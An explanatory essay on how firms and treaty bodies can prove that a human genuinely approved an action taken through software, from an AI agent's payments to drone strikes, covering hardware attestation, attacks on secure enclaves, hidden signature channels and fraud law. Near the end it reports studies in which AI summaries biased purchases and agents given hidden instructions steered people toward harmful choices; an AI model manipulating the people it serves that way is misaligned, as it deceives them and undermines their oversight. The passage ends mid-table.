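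The measurements also identify the software without showing what it does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works at Ritual, a company that builds on attested server chips, gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements, but it does not publish the source code, so a customer can confirm that the right file is running without knowing what is in it.

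For an approval device, outsiders would need to read the source code and compile it themselves into a file with the same hash as the device's software. Altmann expects armies to refuse this for weapons control software, but they might accept it for a small, separate program that only shows a request, waits for the operator and signs.

### A touch, a PIN or a fingerprint

Attestation is simpler for the finance manager's security key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is the latest version of the standard for signing in to websites with such keys, which it calls authenticators. When she registers her security key with the authorization server, the device creates a new cryptographic key pair for that server alone. It can then sign the new public key with an attestation key, so the server can check what type of device created the pair.

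Each later signature also covers two yes-or-no flags. "User present" means the authenticator detected a simple gesture, typically a touch. "User verified" means it accepted a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint.

The touch on a security key could come from anyone. If a manager leaves her key in her laptop, a colleague can approve a payment by touching it. A firm could also automate the touch by fitting a small motor that presses the sensor whenever a request arrives.

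"User verified" is better evidence, but it doesn't identify a person. The authenticator checks the fingerprint itself and sends the server only the result. Under the W3C standard, two verified uses of a key show that the same user performed both, but everyone who shares an authenticator counts as one user. If two colleagues know the authenticator's PIN, or have each enrolled a fingerprint on it, the server can't tell them apart.

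W3C also tells services not to rely on the "user verified" flag the first time a key sets it, because the service has no reason yet to trust the check behind it. The service should then ask for another proof of equal strength. A firm that wants evidence for a court should also have a witness watch the manager enrol her own fingerprint.

The flags don't show what kind of device set them. The standard allows an authenticator to be an ordinary program, and a malicious one could set both flags when no user was there. To accept only hardware authenticators, the server has to require attestation from a manufacturer it trusts.

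Some keys can move between devices, for example through a cloud backup. The attestation then describes the device that created the key, which may not be the one that approved the payment. Another flag, which never changes, shows whether a key can be backed up, so a firm can refuse approvals from those that can.

W3C defines consent as agreeing with what one is asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt, but no authenticator flag records whether the user did so. An authenticator without a screen relies on the laptop to show the prompt, which is why some devices have a trusted display that ordinary software cannot alter.

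### What the verifier may conclude

A normal sign-in signature covers a random challenge and the website's address, so the server has to include the details of the €48,000 transfer in the challenge. If it does, and the attestation is valid and both flags are set, the auditor may conclude that this software, on this chip, reported a verified user when it signed this payment.

To get from there to "the finance manager decided to make this payment", she also has to assume that:

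1. nobody extracted the signing key or the attestation key, or kept a copy from the factory;
2. the software does what its maker claims, and refuses to sign without the check;
3. a living person supplied the touch, PIN or fingerprint;
4. that person was the finance manager, and nobody forced her;
5. the screen showed her the payment that she was signing;
6. she considered the payment and could have refused it.

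Attestation supports only the firm's claims about the software, and only if the keys are safe. The firm can support its claims about the person with a witnessed enrolment or a camera in the room.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Intel and AMD sell server processors with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's operating system should not be able to read or change. The processor can attest to the software inside that area. A firm could run its authorization server there to assure an auditor that nobody had tampered with the program that issues grants.

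Researchers published three attacks on these processors in autumn 2025. All three needed physical access to the server, and none needed expensive equipment.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Intel and AMD, older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory on a machine that still passed its trust checks |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel, older DDR4 memory | A stolen signing key and forged attestations that Intel's checking software accepted |
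| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, newer DDR5 memory | An attestation key stolen from a fully updated Intel machine, and forged attestations |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out the other two attacks. Intel acknowledged that Battering RAM and WireTap can expose attestation keys.

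TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for approvals because it works on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the attack equipment from second-hand parts, though earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign any attestation for Intel's system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one of their forgeries passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. A forger could just as easily have inserted the hash of an honest approval program.

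Chuang and colleagues also presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own. They could then run programs without any protection and still pass Nvidia's check.

The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes according to the forum post and three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker must also control the server's operating system. An outsider would find it hard to gain that control and get into the building, but the server's owner can do both without breaking in.

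The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. This position is reasonable when customers trust the data centre to guard the machines. But Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these machines will remain vulnerable.

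At least one later attack runs entirely in software, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key so that a machine running old, flawed firmware cannot pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors of this kind, that extracts the root secret from which the chip derives those keys. Anyone with that secret could presumably make an outdated machine attest as a current one.

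Another, weaker claim came on 31 March 2026, when a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted an important Intel key from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) replied that he appeared to have extended earlier research, using machines that he physically held and that lacked current updates and a recommended setting. This is reassuring for people who keep their computers updated, but a verifier still has to notice and reject outdated machines, because a cheating owner can choose to run one.

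These attacks show that a valid attestation from a server is weak evidence if someone untrustworthy has been alone with the server. They don't show that the manager's key is unsafe, because none of them targeted security keys, which keep their secrets inside a single chip instead of sending them to separate memory.

### When the suspect owns the device

The difficulty for approval records can be set out as an argument:

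1. An attestation is trustworthy only if the chip's attestation key has stayed secret.
2. Someone who has the chip in private for long enough, with enough skill and money, may be able to extract the key.
3. Makers of server chips promise protection against outsiders and hostile software, and exclude physical attacks like these.
4. The party that the verifier suspects of cheating has the chip in private for months.
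5. Attestation is therefore weakest against the party that the verifier most needs to check.

The claim about what makers promise is true of Intel's and AMD's servers, but not of every device. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases, such as phones and security keys, the owner must not be able to extract the keys. For highly protected devices, they mention hardware that resists attempts to open the chip, disturb its power supply or deduce its secrets from its power use. An approval device could use such hardware.

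A better chip makes extracting the key more expensive, but how much that helps depends on who is cheating. A firm that wants to hide a few unapproved payments is unlikely to hire a laboratory to open a security key when it could ask the manager for her PIN. A state that wants to hide a fleet of autonomous drones might spend millions on extraction, and one success could be enough if every console uses the same design.

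The hardest problem to escape is physical possession of the device. Birkholz and colleagues observe that possession makes many attacks possible, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. A treaty organization would face the second case, because every console it wanted to check would belong to someone else.

The owner may not even need the key. An army could keep one compliant console in an office to answer the inspector's challenges while another machine controlled the drones, much as the researchers borrowed an Nvidia attestation. The treaty could prevent this by requiring each drone to accept only commands signed by the key inside an attested console, but inspectors would then have to check the drones as well.

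### Keeping the owner away from the chip

Inspection works well against changes that leave a trace. An inspector can open a console, compare it with a reference unit and look for extra wires or a motor over the fingerprint sensor. She could also take away a few randomly chosen consoles and dismantle them.

But extracting a key can leave no trace, since the army can remove its equipment afterwards. If extraction takes 15 minutes, as the forum post reports for TEE.fail, an unannounced visit at a random moment in a six-week period has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of interrupting it. Creating new keys at every visit would make any key stolen earlier useless, but the army could steal the new one the same day.

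Between visits, inspectors rely on seals, which are labels, wires or coatings that show damage if someone opens the case. The army could replace a seal with a copy, and it would have months to practise. Inspectors can make this harder by photographing a random pattern on each seal, such as scattered glitter, and checking the seal against the photograph at the next visit. The treaty would also need a rule for broken seals, as it does for lost recordings. The safest rule would be to treat every approval since inspectors last found the seal intact as unproven.

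A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect when someone opens or drills the case, and it immediately erases the keys. This protects against extraction much better than relying on an inspector to find damage later, because the attacker has to defeat the sensors on the first attempt. However, the sensors need constant power, and rough handling in a military vehicle could set them off. An army could lose working consoles to these false alarms, or use them as an excuse for missing approvals. The enclosure also protects only what is inside it, so the army can still choose whose finger goes on the fingerprint reader.

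A console could also contain two chips from different companies, and the drone would fire only if both had signed. As with two approvers, the second chip adds little if the same fault can defeat both.

The 2025 attacks suggest that hardware from different makers can fail together. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each affected both Intel and AMD, and Chuang and colleagues trace much of the trouble to memory encryption that always produces the same output for the same data. Makers that choose the same shortcut will share its weakness, so using several makers protects better against a dishonest maker than against a common design flaw. The forum post's author suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they ship, so that a government could order a company to hand them over, but admits that this is speculative.

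It would be more practical for a firm to let someone else hold the machine. If the authorization server runs in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, the firm's directors cannot attach anything to it. But the attestation has to show where the machine is, and often it doesn't. The forum post points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's attestation for its Azure cloud does include a certificate showing that the machine is in Azure. Intel has published a method for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not yet available when the post appeared.

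Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are already adopting such location checks, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. An auditor who distrusts the firm could then rely on the hosting company, unless the firm's directors can bribe a technician to tamper with the server, which would take 15 minutes of unsupervised access.

Using several hosting companies would help only partly. If each company runs the same calculation, one honest company is enough to reveal a false result. But the manager touches her security key only once, so the other companies can't repeat that step and would have to accept the same report of a touch.

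She also keeps her security key in her pocket, where no hosting company can guard it. A drone console is in an even worse place, a bunker or vehicle among soldiers who work for the army under suspicion.

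## Records that rivals can both trust

The treaty organization could build the consoles itself, which would stop the army from rigging the design. But the army would then worry that a console built by outsiders also reports where its operators are.

When two rivals rely on the same monitoring device, the inspecting side must know that its reports are true. Arms controllers call establishing this *authentication*. The host, whose territory or weapon is being monitored, must know that the device reveals only the agreed information, and establishing that is called *certification*. It is hard to do both because each side wants to be the last to have the device alone.

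### Readings the host can check but not forge

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have placed sensors on each other's territory. The monitoring country feared that the host would replace a suspicious reading with a quiet one, and the host feared that the sensor would also transmit other intelligence.

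*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how to address both fears. In one example, the sensor appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitor accepts a message only if the decrypted text ends in 16 zeros, so a host that invents a message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

If a single key both encrypts and decrypts, a host that can read the messages can also forge them. The monitor could hand over each key after its message had been sent, but the host would have to trust the monitor until then. With a pair of keys, the sensor encrypts with a secret key and the host holds the matching decryption key from the start. The host can then read every message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one.

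The design for seismic sensors put the instrument in a steel tube and set it in concrete in a drill hole. The instrument would generate its key only after both sides had sealed it, so that nobody would know the key. Otherwise a country could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official who knew the key had defected. One side could also build several units and let the other dismantle a few chosen at random. If one of ten units was rigged, dismantling five would give an even chance of finding it. A drone console could generate its keys in the same way, so that neither the army nor the treaty organization ever had a copy.

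### A hidden message in a signature

Simmons also discovered that a host that reads every message can still miss a second one hidden in the signature. He called this a *subliminal channel*.

Some signature methods, such as ElGamal's, use a fresh random number for each signature, and a dishonest sensor can put a secret there instead. In a toy example, the public numbers are 23 and 5, the sensor's secret key is 7, and its public key is 17. The sensor signs the number 10, which means "missile present". It also has to reveal that it is in silo 13, so it uses 13 as its random number. The signature consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*:

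*x* = 5¹³ (mod 23) = 21

10 = 7 × 21 + 13*y* (mod 22), so *y* = 3

Here "mod 22" means the remainder after dividing by 22. The host checks the signature (21, 3) with the public key and finds it valid, because 17²¹ × 21³ and 5¹⁰ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. An accomplice who knows the secret key solves 10 = 7 × 21 + 3*r* (mod 22) and gets *r* = 13. With keys of realistic size, detecting the channel would be as hard for the host as breaking the signature method.

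A slower version works even if the accomplice does not have the secret key. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues explain in *The Newton Channel* that the sensor can try random numbers until ten bits of the signature happen to match the message, which takes about a thousand attempts.

The United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with Soviet sensors reporting only whether each silo was full. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,024, and a sensor that also revealed its location would have shown Moscow where to aim. Anderson and colleagues say that one early design for verification equipment had this weakness. The United States never adopted the plan, and ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons attributed this to cost, not the flaw.

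One remedy is a signature method, such as the basic form of RSA, that allows only one valid signature for each message. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt) proposes methods that provably leave no room for a hidden message. Ed25519 doesn't solve the problem because, although an honest device always produces the same signature for a message, the host cannot check from outside that the device followed the rule.

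Approval records have a similar weakness in the random number that stops outsiders from guessing a record from its hash. A glass box built by outsiders could try random numbers until the hash encoded a few bits about the drone's position. If the army supplies the number instead, the box cannot do this, and the army still cannot swap the recording later.

### Each side trusts its own part

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, offered a solution for two parties who expect each other to lie. It combines two or more authentication channels, and each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Simmons concluded that nobody could make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties colluded. No data would have to stay secret from any of them, and an outside arbiter could also rely on the result.

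A drone could carry one chip from the army and one from the treaty organization, and a strike record would count only if both chips signed it. The chips might still share a design flaw, but their makers are unlikely to cheat together because they have opposite interests.

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and dealt only with manipulation of its data. This is a reasonable simplification for detecting an explosion, because the host has limited control over how the ground shakes. But an army controls whether a soldier presses a button, so two untampered chips can jointly sign a valid record of a staged approval.

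### What warhead inspectors learned

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead can't measure everything, since that could reveal how to build one. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution used an *information barrier*, equipment that takes in secret measurements and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. It would check the plutonium's presence, mass and mix of isotopes.

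*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports that authentication remained unresolved. Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the project, asked how one party could authenticate the equipment without making it less credible to the others. The American and Russian governments ended the project in 2002, calling it a success, but never negotiated the agreements needed to use it.

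Britain and Norway tried to avoid the problem by designing their information barrier together. Hoibraten (2011) says that each country built a prototype from the agreed design, using cheap commercial parts and keeping the device as simple as possible. It measures gamma radiation and shows whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that they tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and then improved its accuracy. They were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object outside the laboratory.

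A similar box could check strike records inside an army's own building. It could show a green light if the command had a valid signature, named the right drone and came before the launch. Someone would still have to watch the video to judge whether the operator seemed to be making a decision, which the box couldn't do.

The two countries also practised an inspection in 2010, with British staff as hosts and Norwegians as inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not tell whether their seals would work or whether the host could fake the radiation measurement. They left with an incomplete picture of the facility, although the hosts' task had been to demonstrate compliance. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on procedures well before any visit and ask why each piece of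 information is secret, because a state could share some of it with a treaty partner.

Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, covers "vintage verification", which uses old chips designed before anyone could have known they would end up in a treaty device. This makes a hidden function unlikely, but chips from the 1970s are too slow to hash live video.

### Who should hold the records and the hashes

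In Altmann's scheme, the state keeps its recordings and the treaty organization holds the hashes. Other parties could hold the hashes instead, and each choice would change who could cheat.

| Holder of the hashes | What the holder learns | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | Nothing new | The state, by replacing a recording and its hash together |
| A treaty organization | The number and times of strikes | The state, with help from inside the organization |
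| An intermediary that both rivals trust | The same | Either rival, if the intermediary favours it |
| The rival | The same, possibly during the fighting | The rival, by denying that it received a hash |
| Several witnesses | The same, for each witness | The state, if enough witnesses help it |

States may not trust a treaty organization, even though it is the natural choice. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, notes that each side did its own checking under two-party treaties and that the move to international bodies raised doubts about their objectivity and competence. Relying on one institution is also a technical risk. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, a Sandia paper about the test-ban treaty, identified the treaty's data centre as a potential single point of failure.

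The rival is a good choice to hold the hashes, because they don't help it forge records. It could sign a receipt for each hash so that it couldn't later deny receiving it. To hide the number of strikes, the army could send one Merkle root every hour, including hours without strikes. The rival would learn nothing from the roots until a dispute, when the army would have to produce a record that matches the root. If the treaty organization also held the individual identifiers, a replacement record would have to match what both of them hold.

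An army could still lose the recording itself. To guard against this, it could deposit an encrypted copy with the treaty organization and split the decryption key among, say, three neutral states, so that any two could open the copy together. The army could not then destroy the evidence, but two of the three states could also open it early, and many armies would not take that risk.

### Choosing what to release, and when

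Delaying the release of a recording protects some secrets better than others. A ground station's location may be worthless to an enemy once the unit has moved, but the sharpness of a drone's camera can stay valuable for years. An army may therefore want to remove parts of a recording as well as delay it.

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device under development at an American national laboratory. It checks that data came from genuine sensors and signs the data. The host reviews the signed data, removes what it must and forwards the rest, which the monitor can still authenticate. A Merkle tree could allow the same kind of removal from a strike recording. If each second of video had its own hash, the army could withhold ten seconds and supply only their hashes.

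The inspector would see which ten seconds were missing. If those seconds covered the trigger press, the remaining video would prove very little, so a treaty should list what an army may never remove, such as the operator's hands and the picture of the target. The host also shouldn't be able to drop a whole record during its review. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes monitoring devices that number every message in order, so a dropped one leaves a gap.

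Altmann leaves open whether states will also publish old recordings to show the world, or their own citizens, that they complied. Publication would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence if the army chose the recordings. If the army released 20 exemplary recordings from 500 strikes, the hashes would show that those 20 were authentic but nothing about the other 480. Choosing the recordings by public lottery after the hashes were deposited would be much more convincing.

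### Auditors, competitors and trade secrets

A firm that pays people to check every payment loses money if a competitor makes the same promise and skips the checks. The competitor's grants could help show whether it does them, but they also contain its suppliers and prices, which it has good reason to hide and which competition law may forbid it to share.

An outside auditor can read the records and report only the verdict, much like an information barrier. But the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next year. Even an honest auditor may have tested only the narrow claim that the client wrote. A competitor should therefore ask for the exact claim and the list of second writers. It would have more reason to believe an auditor appointed and paid by customers or a trade association. Each firm could also send its own auditor, bound to secrecy, and accept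 only a verdict that both auditors had signed.

Limiting what the auditor inspects also helps. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) observes that competition leads states and corporations to guard their AI algorithms closely, and proposes dividing a system into secret "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors examine only the open part, such as the software that releases a weapon, and trace where its instructions come from. If an instruction can come from a secret zone, they assume an AI could have sent it.

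A firm could let an auditor inspect the small program that releases payments while keeping its agent's code private. The auditor could then confirm that the program releases a payment only if it has a grant from the authorization server. She would need a hash of the program to check that the firm hadn't replaced it after her visit.

### Proving that a rule was met without showing the details

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) uses one to show that an agent's request satisfied a policy. The verifier sees a code for the agent, hashes of the request and its circumstances, the policy version, a nonce and a time. The request, the circumstances and the agent's secret key stay private. The proof also shows that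 these private data match the agent's code and the hashes.

For invoice 311, the policy could require a grant signed with the key of a listed approver, for an amount within that person's limit. A competitor could then check that the payment met the rule without learning the supplier, the amount or which manager approved it. The firm would have to write the requirement for human approval into the policy, because the method is about what an agent may do. The proof can't show who held the manager's key.

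The method has other gaps. The prototype does not yet include the hash of the circumstances. The formula for the request's hash contains no random number, so an outsider could guess a predictable payment by hashing the possibilities. The proof system, Groth16, needs a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers from it can forge proofs, so the firm shouldn't run the setup alone. Rivals can run it jointly, and it is safe as long as one participant is honest. This fits Simmons's principle that each party should need to trust only its own contribution.

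Proving that a payment was authorized also doesn't prove that it was made as authorized. Software could prove that it may pay €48,000 to account 7731 and then send a different payment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this gap as a central open problem and separate evidence of identity, authorization and execution. In this example the bank can close the gap because it knows which transfer it made. It could hash those details in the same format and sign the result, and the competitor could compare the two hashes. The bank would also have to state how many payments it made, since a payment without a proof would otherwise go unnoticed.

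### When a state refuses to open a record

A state's refusal to be inspected is ambiguous because honest states also keep secrets. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, early in the Cold War the United States considered disarmament promises empty without adequate control, while the Soviet Union considered inspection of military activities before disarmament close to espionage. SIPRI finds little reason to doubt that both were sincere.

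Excuses for refusing access are not much help either, because a cheating army would presumably plead military secrecy just as an honest one would. When North Korea refused access to IAEA inspectors, it offered a series of mostly invalid explanations and claimed full compliance (Dorn and Scott, 2000).

A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent armies rarely refuse. Suppose one accused army in ten is guilty and guilty armies refuse 90% of the time. If innocent armies refuse 30% of the time, an army that refuses has a 25% chance of being guilty. If innocent armies refuse only 3% of the time, the chance is 77%.

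The treaty can therefore make refusals more informative by giving honest states fewer reasons to refuse. It could let an army delay longer, blur parts of the picture, or show it in the army's own building to an inspector from a neutral country who takes no copy. An army that rejects all of these has a much weaker claim to be protecting a secret.

A treaty might also let each army withhold a few recordings without explanation, but this would make the checks much less effective. In the earlier example, 60 random checks had a 95% chance of exposing an army that lacked human control over 5% of its strikes. If the army could withhold one recording, it would use that to hide a violation, and the chance of exposing the army would fall to 81%. If it could withhold three, the chance would fall to 35%.

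If an army refuses to provide a recording it had agreed to share, the organization can say with certainty that the army has broken its duty to disclose. It should make a separate finding on whether the drone chose the target itself, because the refusal is only some evidence on that question. American reports on treaty compliance already grade such conclusions, using phrases such as "likely violation" when the data or the obligations are unclear (Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

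## Genuine approvals of manipulated or selected information

An army can hand over a recording in full, and the recording can pass every check, while the operator in it is looking at the wrong picture. The finance manager can be in the same position. She uses her own key on an honest device, nobody forces her, and she approves a payment that she would have refused if she had known more. This can happen in three ways:

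| What is wrong | The €48,000 payment | The drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| The screen misstates what she is signing | The screen shows account 7731, but the signed message names account 9026 | The screen shows a truck, but the signed command names a bus |
| The screen is right, but a fact behind it is false | Account 7731 belongs to a fraudster posing as the supplier | An informant lied about what the truck is carrying |
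| The facts are true, but something chose them to get a yes | The summary leaves out that the last delivery never arrived | The software leaves out footage of children climbing into the truck |

Better devices can largely prevent a mismatch between the screen and the signature, but they do very little about lies and omissions.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published five days later, attributed the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity the bureau calls TraderTraitor. By then, the hackers had converted some of the money into Bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses.

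Bybit required several authorized people to approve any transfer from this reserve, and the thieves got those approvals without needing to steal the signers' keys. According to Bybit, the signers' screens described a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed handed control of the reserve to the thieves. Sygnia and Verichains, two security companies that investigated for Bybit, traced the false display to software from Safe, which supplied the wallet. Bybit had an interest in that finding, but Safe also confirmed that the thieves had got in through one of its developers' machines.

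The record of this theft is excellent by most standards. The signatures are on a public blockchain, where anyone can check them and nobody can edit them, and they cover the exact transaction. But a verifier with only that record would conclude that Bybit's own officers had approved handing over $1.5 billion. Requiring several signers did not help much, because they all relied on the same software to see what they were signing.

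### What you see is what you sign

A person reads words on a screen, but her device signs bytes. A program translates the bytes into words, and if it misrepresents the transaction, she reads one transaction and signs another. Engineers call the property she needs *what you see is what you sign*, and a signature alone can't provide it.

A trusted display, which ordinary software cannot alter, works best on the device that holds the signing key. The device reads the message itself, shows "€48,000 to account 9026", and signs only when the manager presses a button on it. Malicious software on her laptop can still change the account number, but the changed number will appear on the display.

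This works only if the device can interpret the message. A payment has only a few fields, so it fits on a tiny screen. Some cryptocurrency transactions run a small program instead, and signing devices have often shown these as a string of code that hardly anyone can read. People sign anyway, which the industry calls blind signing.

She also needs to know which account is the right one. If the laptop shows 9026 as the supplier's account, and the trusted display also shows 9026, the numbers will match and the thief will get the money. She would have to take the account number from somewhere the laptop can't change, such as a paper contract.

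A drone console is much harder to protect this way. The operator needs live video, a map and the box around the vehicle, so the trusted part would have to include the programs that draw them. Inspectors would then have much more software to check.

**A second independent device** receives the payment details by another route. German banks have long offered card readers that show the amount and account number on their own small screens before producing a code for the payment. An attacker then has to deceive the approver on two devices at once. The protection is weaker if the approver reads the invoice and approves the payment on the same phone.

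The second device should work out what the transaction does from the bytes themselves, using different software from the first. If it only repeats the first device's description, it gives the approver no new information.

A 2018 European Union regulation on payment security, which has applied since September 2019, requires banks to make the payer aware of the amount and payee of a remote payment and to tie the authentication code to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid.

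The regulation is looser for batches. If the manager approves twelve payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each payee gets. Software could therefore move €10,000 from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total. A firm that wants proof that she approved each payment should have her sign all twelve amounts.

The link also depends on an accurate display. If malicious software puts account 9026 into the request but shows her 7731, the bank will issue a valid code for 9026. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the integrity of the amount and payee throughout the process, including when they display them.

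Britain has similar rules, but the government has confirmed in a Treasury consultation that it will revoke the authentication requirements in its payment regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible ones, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The consultation also asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to payments by AI agents. Agents make this question harder because there may be no screen at the moment of payment.

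### Real payments to fraudsters

Trusted displays can't prevent *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money and the victim logs in, enters the details and approves the payment herself. Victims in Britain lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. In the first half of 2026 they lost another £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, in 138,345 cases, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

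UK Finance distinguishes two kinds of scam. In *malicious redirection*, the victim means to pay a real supplier or solicitor, but a fraudster has sent her new account details. In a *malicious payee* scam, she pays the person she meant to pay, who then disappears or turns out to have sold her a nonexistent investment.

Banks can help prevent redirection by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account and warning her if they differ. They can do much less about a malicious payee, because the name is correct. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead regardless of warnings, and that these scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual.

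Losses have shifted accordingly, with redirection falling from over half of the total in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Malicious payee scams cost victims £437 million in 2025, 35% more than the year before. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that the trade body attributes the shift to better authentication and fraud detection, which are pushing criminals towards scams in which the victims make the payments. UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost of fraud, so it has a motive to stress that banks have done their part, but its explanation is plausible. A drone console would face the same problem, because an enemy who can't break into a sealed console can still feed false information to the people who decide what it shows.

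### What the law does with a deceived approval

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims of this fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) covers customers who authorized a payment because someone deceived them about who would receive it or what it was for. The customer's bank normally has to repay her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can then recover half from the bank that received the money, which gives that bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

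A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was part of the fraud or was grossly negligent, and the regulator interprets gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness". The bank has to prove the customer's involvement or negligence, and it can't use the negligence exception against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. Ignoring a warning can count as negligence only if the warning was specific and included a clear assessment of how likely the payment was to be a scam, so a general notice to be careful would not qualify. A bank that wants to rely on a warning therefore needs a record of the exact words the customer saw.

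The rule covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a larger firm whose finance manager paid a fake supplier could not use it. It excludes international payments and money that a customer first moves to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine supplier, such as those over faulty goods, because nobody deceived the customer.

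The law accepts that the customer authorized these payments and moves the loss to the banks, although Parliament could have treated them as unauthorized. This approach is a useful model for approval records because it separates whether she approved the payment, which the bank's log can show, from who should bear the consequences, which the log doesn't determine.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that over the first 18 months banks repaid 88% of the money lost in claims that the rule covers. They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. LBC's figure for the first half of 2026 is lower, at 65%, mainly because UK Finance also counts losses outside the rule.

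The regulator sees no sign that people have become less careful because they expect their money back, which was one worry about the rule. *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics' summary of an evaluation the regulator commissioned, estimates that the rule cut losses over Faster Payments, the main British transfer system, by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

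UK Finance reports that losses rose over a similar period. Part of the difference is timing, because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams can take years to realize what happened. UK Finance argues, fairly, that counting by payment date gives an incomplete picture, so the estimated fall may shrink as more victims come forward.

It is still unsettled how careful a deceived person has to be. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on whether to give clearer guidance on this, and to decide in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

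### True facts, chosen to get a yes

Suppose the firm's agent recommends a supplier whose price is €48,000. In its summary, the agent correctly states that the supplier is cheaper than two others and delivered 19 of its last 20 orders on time. It doesn't mention that a fourth supplier offered €41,000, or that the remaining order, the most recent, never arrived.

The way facts are presented affects people's choices even when nothing is left out. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the programme with a certain outcome would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

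AI systems now write many of the summaries people use to make decisions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for review readers. The study was small and the purchases were hypothetical, but the summaries were ordinary ones rather than sales pitches, so an approver could be reading similar ones every day.

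The effect can also be deliberate. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people financial and emotional decisions to discuss with an AI agent, and rated the options before and after. Some people got a neutral agent and others got one with hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option:

| Agent | Moved towards the harmful option, financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
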